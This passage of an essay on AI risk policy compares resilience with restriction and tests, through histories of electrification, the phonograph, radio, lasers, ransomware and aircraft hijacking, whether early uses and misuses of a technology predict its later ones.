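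The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a crisis. It asks whether a government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorist groups in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a fair criticism of open release, but it does not affect the case for early-warning systems or back-up payments.

Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument from catastrophes to more diffuse harms in the *Guide* in September 2025, and contrasted resilience with "the false comfort of prediction". Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares resilience with the main rival policy, restricting who can have powerful AI. They support their case with two examples from the history of computing.

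The first is encryption. The American government worried that encryption software would let criminals hide their communications from the police. It restricted exports, proposed that products include a way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

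The officials could describe the criminal use of encryption before most of its legitimate uses existed, and people who build threat models can easily make the same mistake by counting future harms but not future benefits. The fear had some basis, since criminals do use encryption. Restrictions do not always fail, either. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that controls on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable, because enriched uranium is hard to get.

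Their other example is security-testing software. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it breaks, and a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send the program down each of its possible paths. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan say they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test and funded much of the tools' development. They suggest society may be able to adapt to flaw-finding AI in the same way.

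The comparison with fuzzers is weaker than it looks, because a skilled person usually still has to work out how to exploit a flaw after a fuzzer finds it. AI agents can increasingly do that part as well, so attackers may no longer be held back by a lack of that skill. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect an easy transition either. They recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI.

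The journalist Derek Thompson is not persuaded that resilience is enough. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI. He agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked normal, but asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he goes on to argue that every general-purpose technology creates risks that are hard to infer from earlier ones, and that AI is an extreme case because even its developers do not know what risks will emerge. Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal, and he can understand a plan for the government to stop companies from selling AI products it considers too dangerous.

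Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such restrictions would be very burdensome and achieve little. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the most capable ones, so a government determined to keep a capability out of circulation would have to license new models and control what researchers may publish. Every later technology with dangerous uses could lead to similar demands. They accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

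The two sides agree about more than it appears from this exchange, since Thompson's point that nobody can foresee AI's risks is also one of the main reasons for building resilience. Timing is the harder problem. If restrictions delay a dangerous capability by a few months, the agency still can't finish a payment channel that takes five years unless it started long before.

Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments are bad at building resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many organisations, whereas a president can restrict a company by order. Resilience depends least on forecasts but may be among the slowest policies to carry out, which is a reason to begin before the record shows a need for it.

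Bengio and colleagues also found hardly any research so far on how well resilience measures work against AI risks, and most of the measures are at an early stage. Spending on them is small too. The UK AI Security Institute's seed grants for protecting social systems totalled at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI worldwide reached $33.9 billion in 2024.

With so little money, someone has to decide which systems to strengthen first, and that decision still seems to require prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals and power grids as most in need of help, which is already a judgement about where attacks would do harm. Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to design targeted measures without knowing which risks are most likely or most serious. Bernardi and colleagues write out a threat model first, then look for defences against it.

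The best reply is that planning for resilience requires easier predictions. To compare two systems, the agency can ask what would happen if each failed, how long people could manage without it and how quickly engineers could restore it. It doesn't need to know who would attack or how. Tests and past breakdowns unrelated to crime can provide some of the answers.

After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, for example, New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. The agency could use cases like this to look for systems that many others depend on. Payments are a strong candidate, because a shop that can't take money may soon be unable to pay its suppliers, and a back-up payment channel would help whatever caused the failure.

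This reply is less convincing for defences that work against only one kind of attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, which may help to prevent a biological attack but would not protect a bank. To choose between paying for better screening and paying for the back-up channel, the agency needs at least a rough idea of how likely each attack is, which will have to come from threat models, recorded misuse or both.

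## Did the first uses of earlier technologies predict the later ones?

The case against anchoring depends on the historical claim that the main uses of general-purpose technologies change as complementary innovations arrive. This claim is better tested on lawful uses, because historians have studied them far more closely than crimes such as hijacking and ransomware. The usual evidence is a small set of stories, the best known of which is about electric power in factories.

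### Electric motors in factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that people could have made the same complaint about electricity in 1900. By then the first power stations were almost twenty years old, but electric light reached only about 3% of American homes, and electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery.

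Thomas Edison's companies first sold electricity for lighting, starting in the early 1880s, and their generators were little used during the day. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the companies encouraged customers to buy motors because daytime power cost little extra to supply. By 1889 American factories had a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about a quarter of one percent of the factories' total horsepower. More than a quarter of the electric motor horsepower was in printing and publishing.

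A typical factory then took its power from one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

The first factories to use electric motors put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the rest of the layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the mill floor looked much as it had before.

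During the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft and its own motor. They could then switch off one department while the others worked, or put a department in a separate wing. This change typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, move heavy parts by crane and let in more daylight. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Devine cites reports from 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even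 if they had needed several times as much power.

Even so, electric motors took decades to become dominant. Their share of the capacity for driving machinery rose from under 5% in 1899 to about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. These figures include motors that still turned shafts. Devine thinks unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the delay in electrifying factories mainly to the cost of abandoning factories that still worked. A mill built around a steam engine might have many years of service left, so its owner had little reason to replace it. Most machine tools also still came with pulleys and had no place to mount a motor, and as late as 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Many small firms could not afford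 a generator and had to wait for a utility to supply them. Few architects and engineers had designed an electric factory.

When the new factories spread, manufacturing productivity surged. Output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. David linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors. He and Wright later warned against a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and wages had risen 50% to 70% faster than prices in a decade, which gave employers a new reason to reorganise just as the technology was ready.

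This is good evidence that a technology's largest benefits can arrive decades after its first use, but weaker evidence that its main uses change. Electric motors drove looms and lathes, as steam engines had. Electric light, the first thing Edison's power stations sold, is still in almost every building.

By 1904 most engineers who followed the subject expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large machines, although they could not say when. David calls this "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because people could see the distant future more clearly than the steps leading to it. Predictions about who would benefit were less accurate. *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* (Wengenroth, 1993) reports that early supporters valued electric drive as a way to revive small craft workshops and overcome centralised industry. Electric drive went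 on to power mass production instead.

### Why new technologies spread slowly

Others besides factory owners also waited, and Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a more general problem in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). Suppose one company makes computer chips and another designs products around them. Better chips make the designer's work more valuable, and more products give the chip-maker a larger market. But each company pays the full cost of its own research while part of the benefit goes to the other. So both spend less on research than would be best for the two together, and each has a reason to wait for the other to make progress first.

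The first customers for a new technology are often those who can benefit from a crude and expensive version without waiting for anything else. Makers of hearing aids were among the first to adopt the transistor, the electronic switch that replaced the vacuum tube, because they badly needed a small, low-power component. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the telephone industry took much longer to adopt it, although Bell Labs had developed the transistor largely with telephones in mind. Early adoption can therefore be a better guide to who was able to start quickly than to who would eventually benefit most.

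Even after a company adopts a technology, productivity statistics may misrepresent its progress. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why with a mathematical model. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It buys new software and moves ten of them from production to redesigning procedures and training the others. Output falls to 90 units with the same number of employees, so measured productivity drops by 10%. But if the new procedures and training are worth ten units, the company's true output is still 100.

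A few years later, all 100 are back in production, and the new procedures let them make 120 units. Measured productivity is now 20% higher than at the start, but some of that gain is a return on the earlier work. If a year's use of the procedures is worth 12 units, only the other 8 are an improvement beyond that return. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, a little like the letter J.

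Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate these hidden investments. If a company's market value rises by more than the company has spent on visible assets, they treat much of the difference as the value of things like training and new procedures. In the 2021 version, they estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official measure after allowing for hidden investments related to computer hardware and software. The method assumes that investors value companies correctly, so a stock-market bubble could look like a large investment in know-how.

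In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely between technologies and countries, and was shorter for newer technologies.

None of this work measures which uses prevail. Comin and Hobijn, for example, tracked electricity in kilowatt-hours, which do not show whether it lit lamps or drove lathes. A technology can take a century to spread while its main use stays the same, or reach half the population within a decade while its main use changes twice. Long delays therefore do not prove that first uses are poor guides to later ones, which would take evidence about the uses themselves.

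### The phonograph, radio and the laser

In 1878, Edison published a list of ten uses for his new phonograph in the *North American Review*. He put dictating letters first, recorded books for blind people second, teaching elocution third, and music fourth. The list also included clocks that spoke the time and recordings of the last words of the dying.

When an improved phonograph went on sale in the late 1880s, companies marketed it mainly for office dictation, and it did poorly. In 1889 a businessman in San Francisco put coin-operated phonographs in a saloon, where customers paid to hear music. Within a few years entertainment had become the main business, against Edison's wishes.

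Edison predicted that people would use the phonograph for music, although the example is often used to show that inventors cannot predict how people will use their inventions. His mistake was to rank music below dictation. The 2018 forecasts of AI misuse by Brundage and colleagues had much the same weakness. A list of possibilities without a ranking is of limited use to anyone who has to divide a budget.

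Radio began as a way to send messages from one point to another. Guglielmo Marconi expected to sell it to shipping companies, navies and newspapers, which needed to communicate where nobody could lay a wire. Anyone with a receiver could listen in, which seemed a defect. Regular broadcasting, whose main attraction was that anyone could listen, started only in 1920. By 1930 about 40% of American households had a radio.

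Whether a technology's first use predicted its later ones can depend on when someone checks. Marconi expected radio to carry messages between two points. Someone judging that expectation in 1930 would have said he had missed radio's main use. Billions of people now carry mobile phones, which also communicate by radio, so someone today might say he was right, although about a very different device.

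The laser is a better example of a technology whose later use nobody could have predicted from the early record. The economist Nathan Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) that lawyers at Bell Labs at first hesitated to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business. Lasers later came to carry most long-distance telephone calls, but this required glass fibre clear enough to carry light over long distances, which did not exist until 1970, ten years after the first working laser.

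Rosenberg gives several reasons why such mistakes are common. New technologies tend to work badly at first, so people judge them by properties that will soon improve. Inventors are often trying to solve one narrow problem and do not look for others. Many uses depend on a second invention, as the laser depended on glass fibre, and somebody would have to predict both. People also find it hard to imagine a whole new system when they have only seen the old one. Finally, a use can be technically possible and still fail because customers do not want it at the price.

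Only some of these reasons apply to a technology that has been in use for a while. By 1895 phonograph companies knew that dictation was selling badly and music was selling well, so five more years of records had greatly improved the forecast. More years of records would not have improved a forecast for the laser in the same way before 1970, because a complementary technology was missing and there was nothing to observe. When a use is absent from early records, an agency relying on them should therefore ask whether people could have tried it and chose not to, or whether something still prevents them from trying it.

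### Electricity in war

Ding and Dafoe offer the most detailed study of how a general-purpose technology changed one field. They examine how armed forces adopted electricity from the late nineteenth century onwards and make three claims about the effects.

They argue, first, that electricity had broad effects. It improved searchlights, telegraphs, submarine engines, the aiming and firing of guns, and much else, rather than producing one decisive weapon. By 1960 electrical equipment made up 30% of the cost of a British warship.

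They also claim that much of electricity's effect was indirect, because it helped factories make more of everything. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were building 30,000 a year by the end. Someone who listed only electrical weapons would have missed this effect. Governments at war also spent vast sums and redirected whole industries, so cheap electricity was not the only cause of the increase.

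Ding and Dafoe also argue that the largest effects came late. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but Britain's navy did not equip its fleet with radio until 1900, and its worldwide coverage was still patchy in 1914. The American navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio, partly because ships' captains saw it as a threat to their authority. Radar, which rests on principles Hertz had demonstrated, became important only in the Second World War.

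The study includes several failed forecasts. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s predicted rays that would transform warfare and engines that would kill with electric shocks. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could destroy whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and a leading promoter of electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

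Ding and Dafoe present these errors as evidence that early observers could not foresee the effects of electricity. But the errors also support starting from the record of early uses. Fiske wrote in 1890 that the telegraph was the main military use of electricity on land, apart from setting off mines. In the First World War, some of the most important uses were again in communications, including the interception of German messages. Someone who had expected communications to remain important would have done better than the people who predicted death rays. They would still have missed radar, which was a new use, and Fiske's mistake about radio shows that knowing the right category is not always enough.

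Ding and Dafoe then ask why some countries gained more than others. They compare Britain with Russia, which had some early successes. Russian naval officers were so skilled with electric mines that Japan sent a delegation to learn from them in 1877, and in 1904 Russian forces were the first to jam enemy radio in combat. Yet Russia entered the First World War badly short of communications equipment. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned that army's marching orders from its messages, and they took 100,000 Russian prisoners in the battle.

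Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's weak electrical industry, which relied on foreign suppliers for essential parts. To rule out that Russia was behind in everything, they also look at submarines. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. They conclude that a country can master a narrow technology with a small group of specialists, but needs a broad base of skills and suppliers to benefit fully from electricity.

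The submarine comparison is clever, but Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines too and ran into trouble when the war cut off supplies. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case can only support limited conclusions. Still, observers could learn little from Russia's early success with mines and jamming about how well it would use electricity later, because a good start in one application does not show that the complements for other applications exist.

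### Famous surprises and ordinary cases

People retell these stories because the outcomes are surprising, so a collection of them will overstate how often first uses give way to others. It is easy to find technologies whose first uses lasted. People still use sewing machines to sew, and motor vehicles have carried people and goods from the start. Doctors used X-rays to look for broken bones and bullets within weeks of learning about them in early 1896, and medical imaging is still their best-known use.

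The table gives approximate dates for four technologies whose main use or arrangement changed and two whose main use did not.

| Technology | First main use | What replaced it as the main use | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Pumping water out of mines | Driving factories, trains and ships | A century |
| Electric motor in factories | Turning the existing shafts | Driving individual machines | 40 years |
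| Radio | Messages to and from ships | Broadcasting | 20 to 25 years |
| Phonograph | Office dictation | Music | Less than 10 years |
| X-rays | Medical imaging | Nothing so far | More than 125 years |
| Motor vehicle | Carrying people and goods | Nothing so far | More than 125 years |

Six hand-picked cases cannot give an average, but they show why the length of a plan matters. In most years, a forecast that the main use would stay the same for another year would have been right for all six technologies. The same forecast over fifteen years would have been wrong for the phonograph in 1888 and radio in 1910, but right for the steam engine through most of the eighteenth century, even though steam is a standard example of a technology whose uses changed.

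A deeper problem with using general-purpose technologies as evidence is that economists put a technology in this class partly because people found many uses for it. A technology that kept a single use would not be on the list, so we should expect those on the list to have acquired new ones. David and Wright also worry that the lists have become too long, and discuss one that includes railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet. That longer list contains more technologies that kept their first use, so whether first uses predicted later ones depends partly on which list one chooses.

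New uses of a technology can also arrive without displacing the old ones. People kept buying electric lamps after electric motors came into use. New uses therefore don't show that the first one has become less important.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one use. Telegraphs and radios are different uses of electricity under a narrow definition, but a broader one would count both as communication. Broad categories will therefore seem to last longer. An agency might be able to use a broad category to decide how many specialists to hire, but narrow categories matter more when those specialists have to design something.

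A fair test would choose technologies without regard to how they turned out, so that it included the failures. Researchers could, for example, take every invention shown at an industrial exhibition in a given year. They would define the uses in advance, measure each one by spending or hours, and record which was largest after five, fifteen and thirty years. They could then compare the accuracy of two forecasts, one that assumed the largest early use would remain the largest and one that engineers made at the time.

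Neither Rosenberg nor Ding and Dafoe try to count how often a technology's first uses were a poor guide to its later ones, and Comin and Hobijn measured something else. The historical evidence therefore shows that first uses can be a poor guide to uses fifteen or more years later, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens. It also offers little support for ignoring early uses when predicting only one or two years ahead.

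### How fast AI is spreading

If AI is spreading much faster than electricity did, its uses might also change sooner. The comparison depends heavily on whether one measures reach (the share of people or firms that use AI at all) or depth (how much of their activity involves it).

Measured by the share of people who use it, AI has spread very quickly. In their regular survey of American adults, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of those aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. They estimated that personal computers had reached only about 20% three years after the first IBM PC, and the internet about 30% three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

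The same survey gives a different impression when use is measured by working time. Respondents used generative AI for about 5.7% of all working hours, which was well above the 2024 estimates and has probably risen since. Electric motors had a similar share of factory power in about 1900, but working hours and horsepower are not comparable, so the similarity does not show that AI is 25 years from changes like those electrification brought to factories in the 1920s.

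Estimates of how many firms use AI can depend heavily on how use is defined. The United States Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Late in 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share that said yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. It was around 18% in early 2026. These figures don't distinguish a firm where one employee has drafted an email with AI from a firm that has reorganised around it.

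AI's reach can grow quickly because most of what people need to use it is already in place. A person can try a chatbot with only a phone and an internet connection, whereas lighting a house required a utility to run a wire to it and somebody to install the lamps. Depth of use usually depends on slower changes inside organisations, which are more like the tasks that delayed electric factories.

David noticed another difference that could make depth grow more slowly with computers than it did with electricity. Old factories eventually wore out, and their owners had to build new ones. A company's records and procedures do not wear out in the same way, so nothing forces it to redesign them. However, AI systems can now write software and do some of the redesign themselves.

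Ding and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that if AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Their estimate assumes that armed forces must retrain people and reorganise before they benefit fully, so it applies much less to uses that need only one person with a phone. Because so many people are already experimenting, these uses could change within a few years, as the phonograph's did, while uses that depend on redesigning a hospital or army take decades.

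## How the misuse of earlier technologies changed

Lawful uses of a technology are an imperfect guide to criminal ones, because the police try to shut criminals down. Some crimes have changed a great deal as technology spread, while others have kept the same form for decades. Ransomware, which makes a victim's files unreadable until the victim pays, is a good first case because we can say fairly precisely what criminals lacked at each stage.

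### Ransomware before Bitcoin

The first known ransomware appeared in December 1989. According to Purdue cyberTAP, Joseph Popp distributed around 20,000 floppy disks that were supposed to contain information about AIDS. Once the user had started the computer 90 times, a program from the disk scrambled the file names and displayed a demand for $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama.

Popp made little money. The program's code contained the key for restoring the names, so experts could extract it and undo the damage without paying. The payment method was just as weak. Slashdot's *The Bizarre Story of the Man Who Invented Ransomware in 1989* (2021) relays a press report that police identified Popp as the owner of the box and charged him with blackmail.

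*Cryptovirology* (Young and Yung, 1996) showed how an attacker could solve the problem with the key by using public-key cryptography, in which one key locks a file and a different key unlocks it. If the program contains only the locking key, experts who take it apart won't learn how to recover the files, because the attacker has kept the other key.

They made less progress on collecting the ransom. In their basic example, the victim telephones the attacker, although they noted that the two could instead exchange encrypted messages on a public bulletin board. They did not explain how the money would change hands safely. They did warn that a virus could lock up the electronic cash on someone's computer and its author could demand half of it, though electronic money barely existed at the time.

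Two decades after this work, Young and Yung wrote in *Cryptovirology*, published in Communications of the ACM, that they had proposed extorting electronic money and that criminals were now doing so with Bitcoin. This gives their earlier work slightly too much credit, since the 1996 passage treats electronic money as something to seize rather than as a way for victims to pay. But they had seen, 13 years before Bitcoin existed, that the two technologies would be dangerous together.

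Few people took the warning seriously. Some told Young and Yung that the attack would gain a criminal no more than deleting the hard drive would, and others told them that no victim would ever pay. One reviewer thought their 2004 book was of "little practical use" to people who studied malicious software. Victims did turn out to pay, but the sceptics were right for about 17 years that there was little to worry about.

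A correct forecast does not justify every defence proposed with it. Young and Yung recommended regular backups, which are cheap and also help when a disk fails. They also wanted strict control over access to encryption tools, which would have been hard to maintain once every web browser needed encryption.

Criminals first used a version of the 1996 scheme in GPCode, which appeared in late 2004. Many GPCode versions had faults that let victims recover their files. Hampton and Baig (2015), in *Ransomware*, compared the features of 29 ransomware versions released between 1989 and 2015. Their comparison shows a GPCode version with strong, well-implemented encryption in November 2010, although elsewhere they date the first strong encryption to 2013. If the earlier date is right, criminals had good enough encryption for more than two years before ransomware took off, so something else must have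 held them back.

The most likely obstacle was payment. Hampton and Baig explain that extortion was complicated and risky because criminals needed a company to process the money and had to contact the victim repeatedly. They could make money while attracting less attention by stealing bank passwords or renting out networks of hijacked computers.

A similar crime shows how much payment mattered. Until 2011, scammers frightened people into buying useless programs to remove viruses that did not exist, and many victims paid by credit card. Then a crackdown cut the scammers off from card payments, and the business collapsed almost immediately, even though the fake warnings would have been just as convincing as before.

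Bitcoin, which started in 2009, lets people send money without a company that can refuse or reverse the payment. CryptoLocker, in 2013, was the first ransomware in Hampton and Baig's sample to accept it, and about three-quarters of the later ransomware versions in the sample did too. They cite a report that ransomware grew by 500% in 2013. The four-year delay may be because Bitcoin itself depended on other developments, such as exchanges where an ordinary victim could buy some.

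Criminals could collect ransoms before Bitcoin, though not very well. Hampton and Baig's comparison shows that even the GPCode of 2004 used a semi-anonymous payment service. Bitcoin payments can also be traced, because anyone can inspect the record of transactions. Hampton and Baig also say that ransomware needed anonymous communication to succeed, and that CTB-Locker was the first to combine this with strong encryption and Bitcoin. But CTB-Locker appeared in July 2014, after the growth they describe, so anonymous communication probably helped but wasn't essential.

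Once criminals could collect ransoms reliably, they soon changed their targets. Popp had asked individuals for $189, but in 2016 a Hollywood hospital paid $17,000 in bitcoin to recover its systems. The Atlantic Council (2022) found that between 2016 and 2019 criminals moved from automated campaigns against many computers to targeted extortion of organisations. Targeted extortion was more profitable and more disruptive, and it attracted well-organised gangs. In 2021 one such attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline.

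Ransomware took 24 years to get from Popp's disks to CryptoLocker, but its main target changed from home computers to companies only three to six years later. If a government had started a five-year project in 2014 to protect home computers from ransomware, the gangs would already have been concentrating on companies by the time it finished.

### What an analyst would have put first in 2005

The *2005 CSI/FBI Computer Crime and Security Survey* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2005) was one of two well-known American records of computer crime available that year. It collected answers from 700 security specialists about the previous year. The 639 who estimated their losses reported $130 million in total. Viruses accounted for about a third of this, followed by unauthorised access to information and theft of company secrets. The list of losses had no category for extortion.

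The other record was the FBI's count of complaints from the public. The FBI (2006) reported that 63% of the fraud complaints it referred to the authorities in 2005 were about online auctions. Undelivered goods and missing payments made up another 16%, and card fraud nearly 7%.

An analyst with only these records would have ranked viruses as the top threat to organisations and auction fraud as the top threat to the public. The analyst might also have thought the problem was shrinking, because the average loss in the survey had fallen by 61% in a year. Gordon and colleagues warned that respondents had probably left out hard-to-measure costs, such as lost sales. But nothing in either record pointed to ransomware.

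This ranking would have served well for a year and reasonably well for five, since ransomware was still rare in 2010. By 2020 it would have been badly out of date. The broad category of malicious software would have lasted better, because it includes both viruses and ransomware. An analyst who bought backups to protect against destructive viruses would have been partly prepared for ransomware by accident.

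The analyst could have done better by adding Young and Yung's work to the record. GPCode had recently shown that criminals were interested in the idea, and asking why they were not making much money from it would have led the analyst to the payment problem. Nobody in 2005 could have predicted when someone would solve that problem, but an analyst who knew about it would have had a reason to pay attention to Bitcoin in 2009. Doing so would have given the analyst four years' notice of CryptoLocker, plenty of time to train staff and nearly enough to build a back-up payment channel.

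Records of past incidents were a poor place to look for warning of ransomware, because criminals did not invent most of the technology it relied on. Two academic cryptographers described the encryption scheme, and Bitcoin was developed independently of ransomware gangs. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* reports that the cybercrime underground rarely produces new classes of technology, and is better at adapting what companies, academics and governments have developed and finding ways to make money from it.

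### A six-stage model of criminal innovation

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) puts cases like this into a general model, which treats online criminals as entrepreneurs who must start a business and then make it grow. In a summary on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers write that these criminals are trying to run a technology company "with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall", because, unlike ordinary start-ups, they cannot raise venture capital and must pay for new products out of their profits.

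The model has six stages, and ransomware fits them fairly well:

- **Preconditions** make the crime possible at all. Victims had to keep valuable files on computers that strangers could reach, and criminals needed a way to lock those files.
- **Barriers to entry** keep most would-be criminals out. Writing good encryption software was difficult, as GPCode's faults show. Gangs later lowered this barrier by selling ransomware as a service, so that customers could use it without writing their own.
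- **Paths to scale** turn a few successful crimes into an industry. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a division of labour in which "initial access brokers" break into company networks and sell the access to less experienced criminals, who carry out the extortion. Young and Yung think press coverage helped too, because each report of a successful attack attracted more criminals.
- **Bottlenecks** slow the growth. Payment was the worst one before Bitcoin, and gangs still have to negotiate with victims and turn the ransom into money they can spend.
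- **Weak defenders** let the crime continue. The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries, partly because many organisations had not installed an available update.
- **Saturation** eventually limits the profits, as criminals compete for the same victims or the victims stop paying.

Ransomware may be reaching saturation. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, but 28% of victims paid, the lowest share on record. Chainalysis had so far traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, almost the same as its first estimate for 2024, so the average income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to rise as it identifies more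 payments, and gangs may exaggerate their claims.

The model explains why a crime can stay small for decades and then grow quickly. When someone removes one bottleneck, all the work others have already done on the remaining stages becomes useful at once. The model also suggests why the earliest misuses of a technology tend to be those that pay quickly. Criminals who must live on their profits cannot wait ten years for a missing complement.

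The model's predictive power is less clear. Anderson and colleagues say it may help forecast which new crimes will succeed, and that it can identify those that, like ransomware, could become a serious problem. But they published it in 2021, when ransomware was already a serious problem. A fair test would be to use the model to predict which of several new crimes will grow, and to record those predictions. The model also assumes that offenders want money, so it is less useful for terrorism, where some of the worst changes have occurred.

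### Aircraft hijacking and the attacks of 2001

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized more than 100 American aircraft. Many of them wanted to go to Cuba, and some later ones demanded money. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper collected $200,000 and escaped by parachute. Killing everyone on board would have defeated the purpose of either kind of hijacking.

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, describes the "Common Strategy" that airlines had taught their crews with the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Crews were to give hijackers what they wanted, land the aircraft safely and leave the rest to the police or the army. The FAA had found that the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. The advice was sensible for most hijackings and probably saved lives.

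It did not help in 2001, when 19 hijackers seized four aircraft to use as weapons and killed nearly 3,000 people. The hijackers included trained pilots, so they did not need the crews' cooperation, and they had no demands to negotiate.

The Commission found that in August 1999 the FAA's intelligence staff considered a suicide hijacking by Osama bin Laden's organisation, but thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. This is a clear case of anchoring. The analysts considered the right scenario but discounted it because earlier hijackers had wanted to bargain. They also had some evidence against that assumption, since the men who hijacked an Air France jet in 1994 were thought to have planned to destroy it over Paris.

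The airport checks relied on a similar assumption, that an attacker would want to survive. On the morning of the attacks, a computer system selected Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers, for extra security. The only consequence was that staff kept his bags off the plane until they knew he had boarded. That precaution works against someone who checks in a bomb and stays behind, but not against someone who intends to die.

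Still, the older defences had helped a good deal. In January 1973 American airports began to screen all passengers and their hand luggage. Hijackings fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to a handful a year, although an agreement with Cuba to punish or return hijackers also helped. Screening even limited the weapons available to the attackers of 2001. They relied on short knives, which the rules allowed, and there is no good evidence that they had guns. On the fourth aircraft, passengers who had heard about the other attacks by telephone fought back, and the plane crashed in a field instead of reaching its target.

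The FAA therefore needed some protection, such as stronger cockpit doors, against hijackers who did not want to negotiate, as well as its defenses against ordinary hijackings. After the attacks, airlines had until April 2003 to fit stronger doors, which suggests a lead time of about a year and a half. The doors would have been fairly cheap compared with the harm, although it is easier to identify the right precaution afterwards than to choose it beforehand from a long list of unlikely threats.

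The new cockpit doors also created a danger. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. The doors' designers had assumed that an attacker would be on the passengers' side. Threat models revised after the worst incident on record can become anchored to that incident instead of earlier ones.

### Dynamite and vehicle bombs

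People began using dynamite for serious crimes much sooner after its invention. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867. In December 1875 a man tried to sink a ship for the insurance money with a time bomb, but the bomb exploded on the dock in Bremerhaven and killed about 80 people. By the early 1880s revolutionaries had set off dynamite in the Russian tsar's Winter Palace, and Irish republicans were bombing British cities.

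These political attacks killed fewer people than the Bremerhaven bomb, but they did more to change how governments worked. Britain tightened its explosives law in 1883, and London's police set up a special branch to deal with the Irish bombers. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also link the terrorism that followed dynamite's invention to the growth of FBI surveillance.

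Vehicle bombs developed more slowly. In September 1920 a bomb in a horse-drawn wagon killed nearly 40 people on Wall Street. Armed groups used vehicle bombs at times over the following decades, and in 1983 two suicide truck bombs in Beirut killed 241 American and 58 French service members. The table compares these cases with ransomware and hijacking.

| Technology | Early recorded misuse | Later misuse with greater effects | Years between | What was missing at first |
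|---|---|---|---|---|
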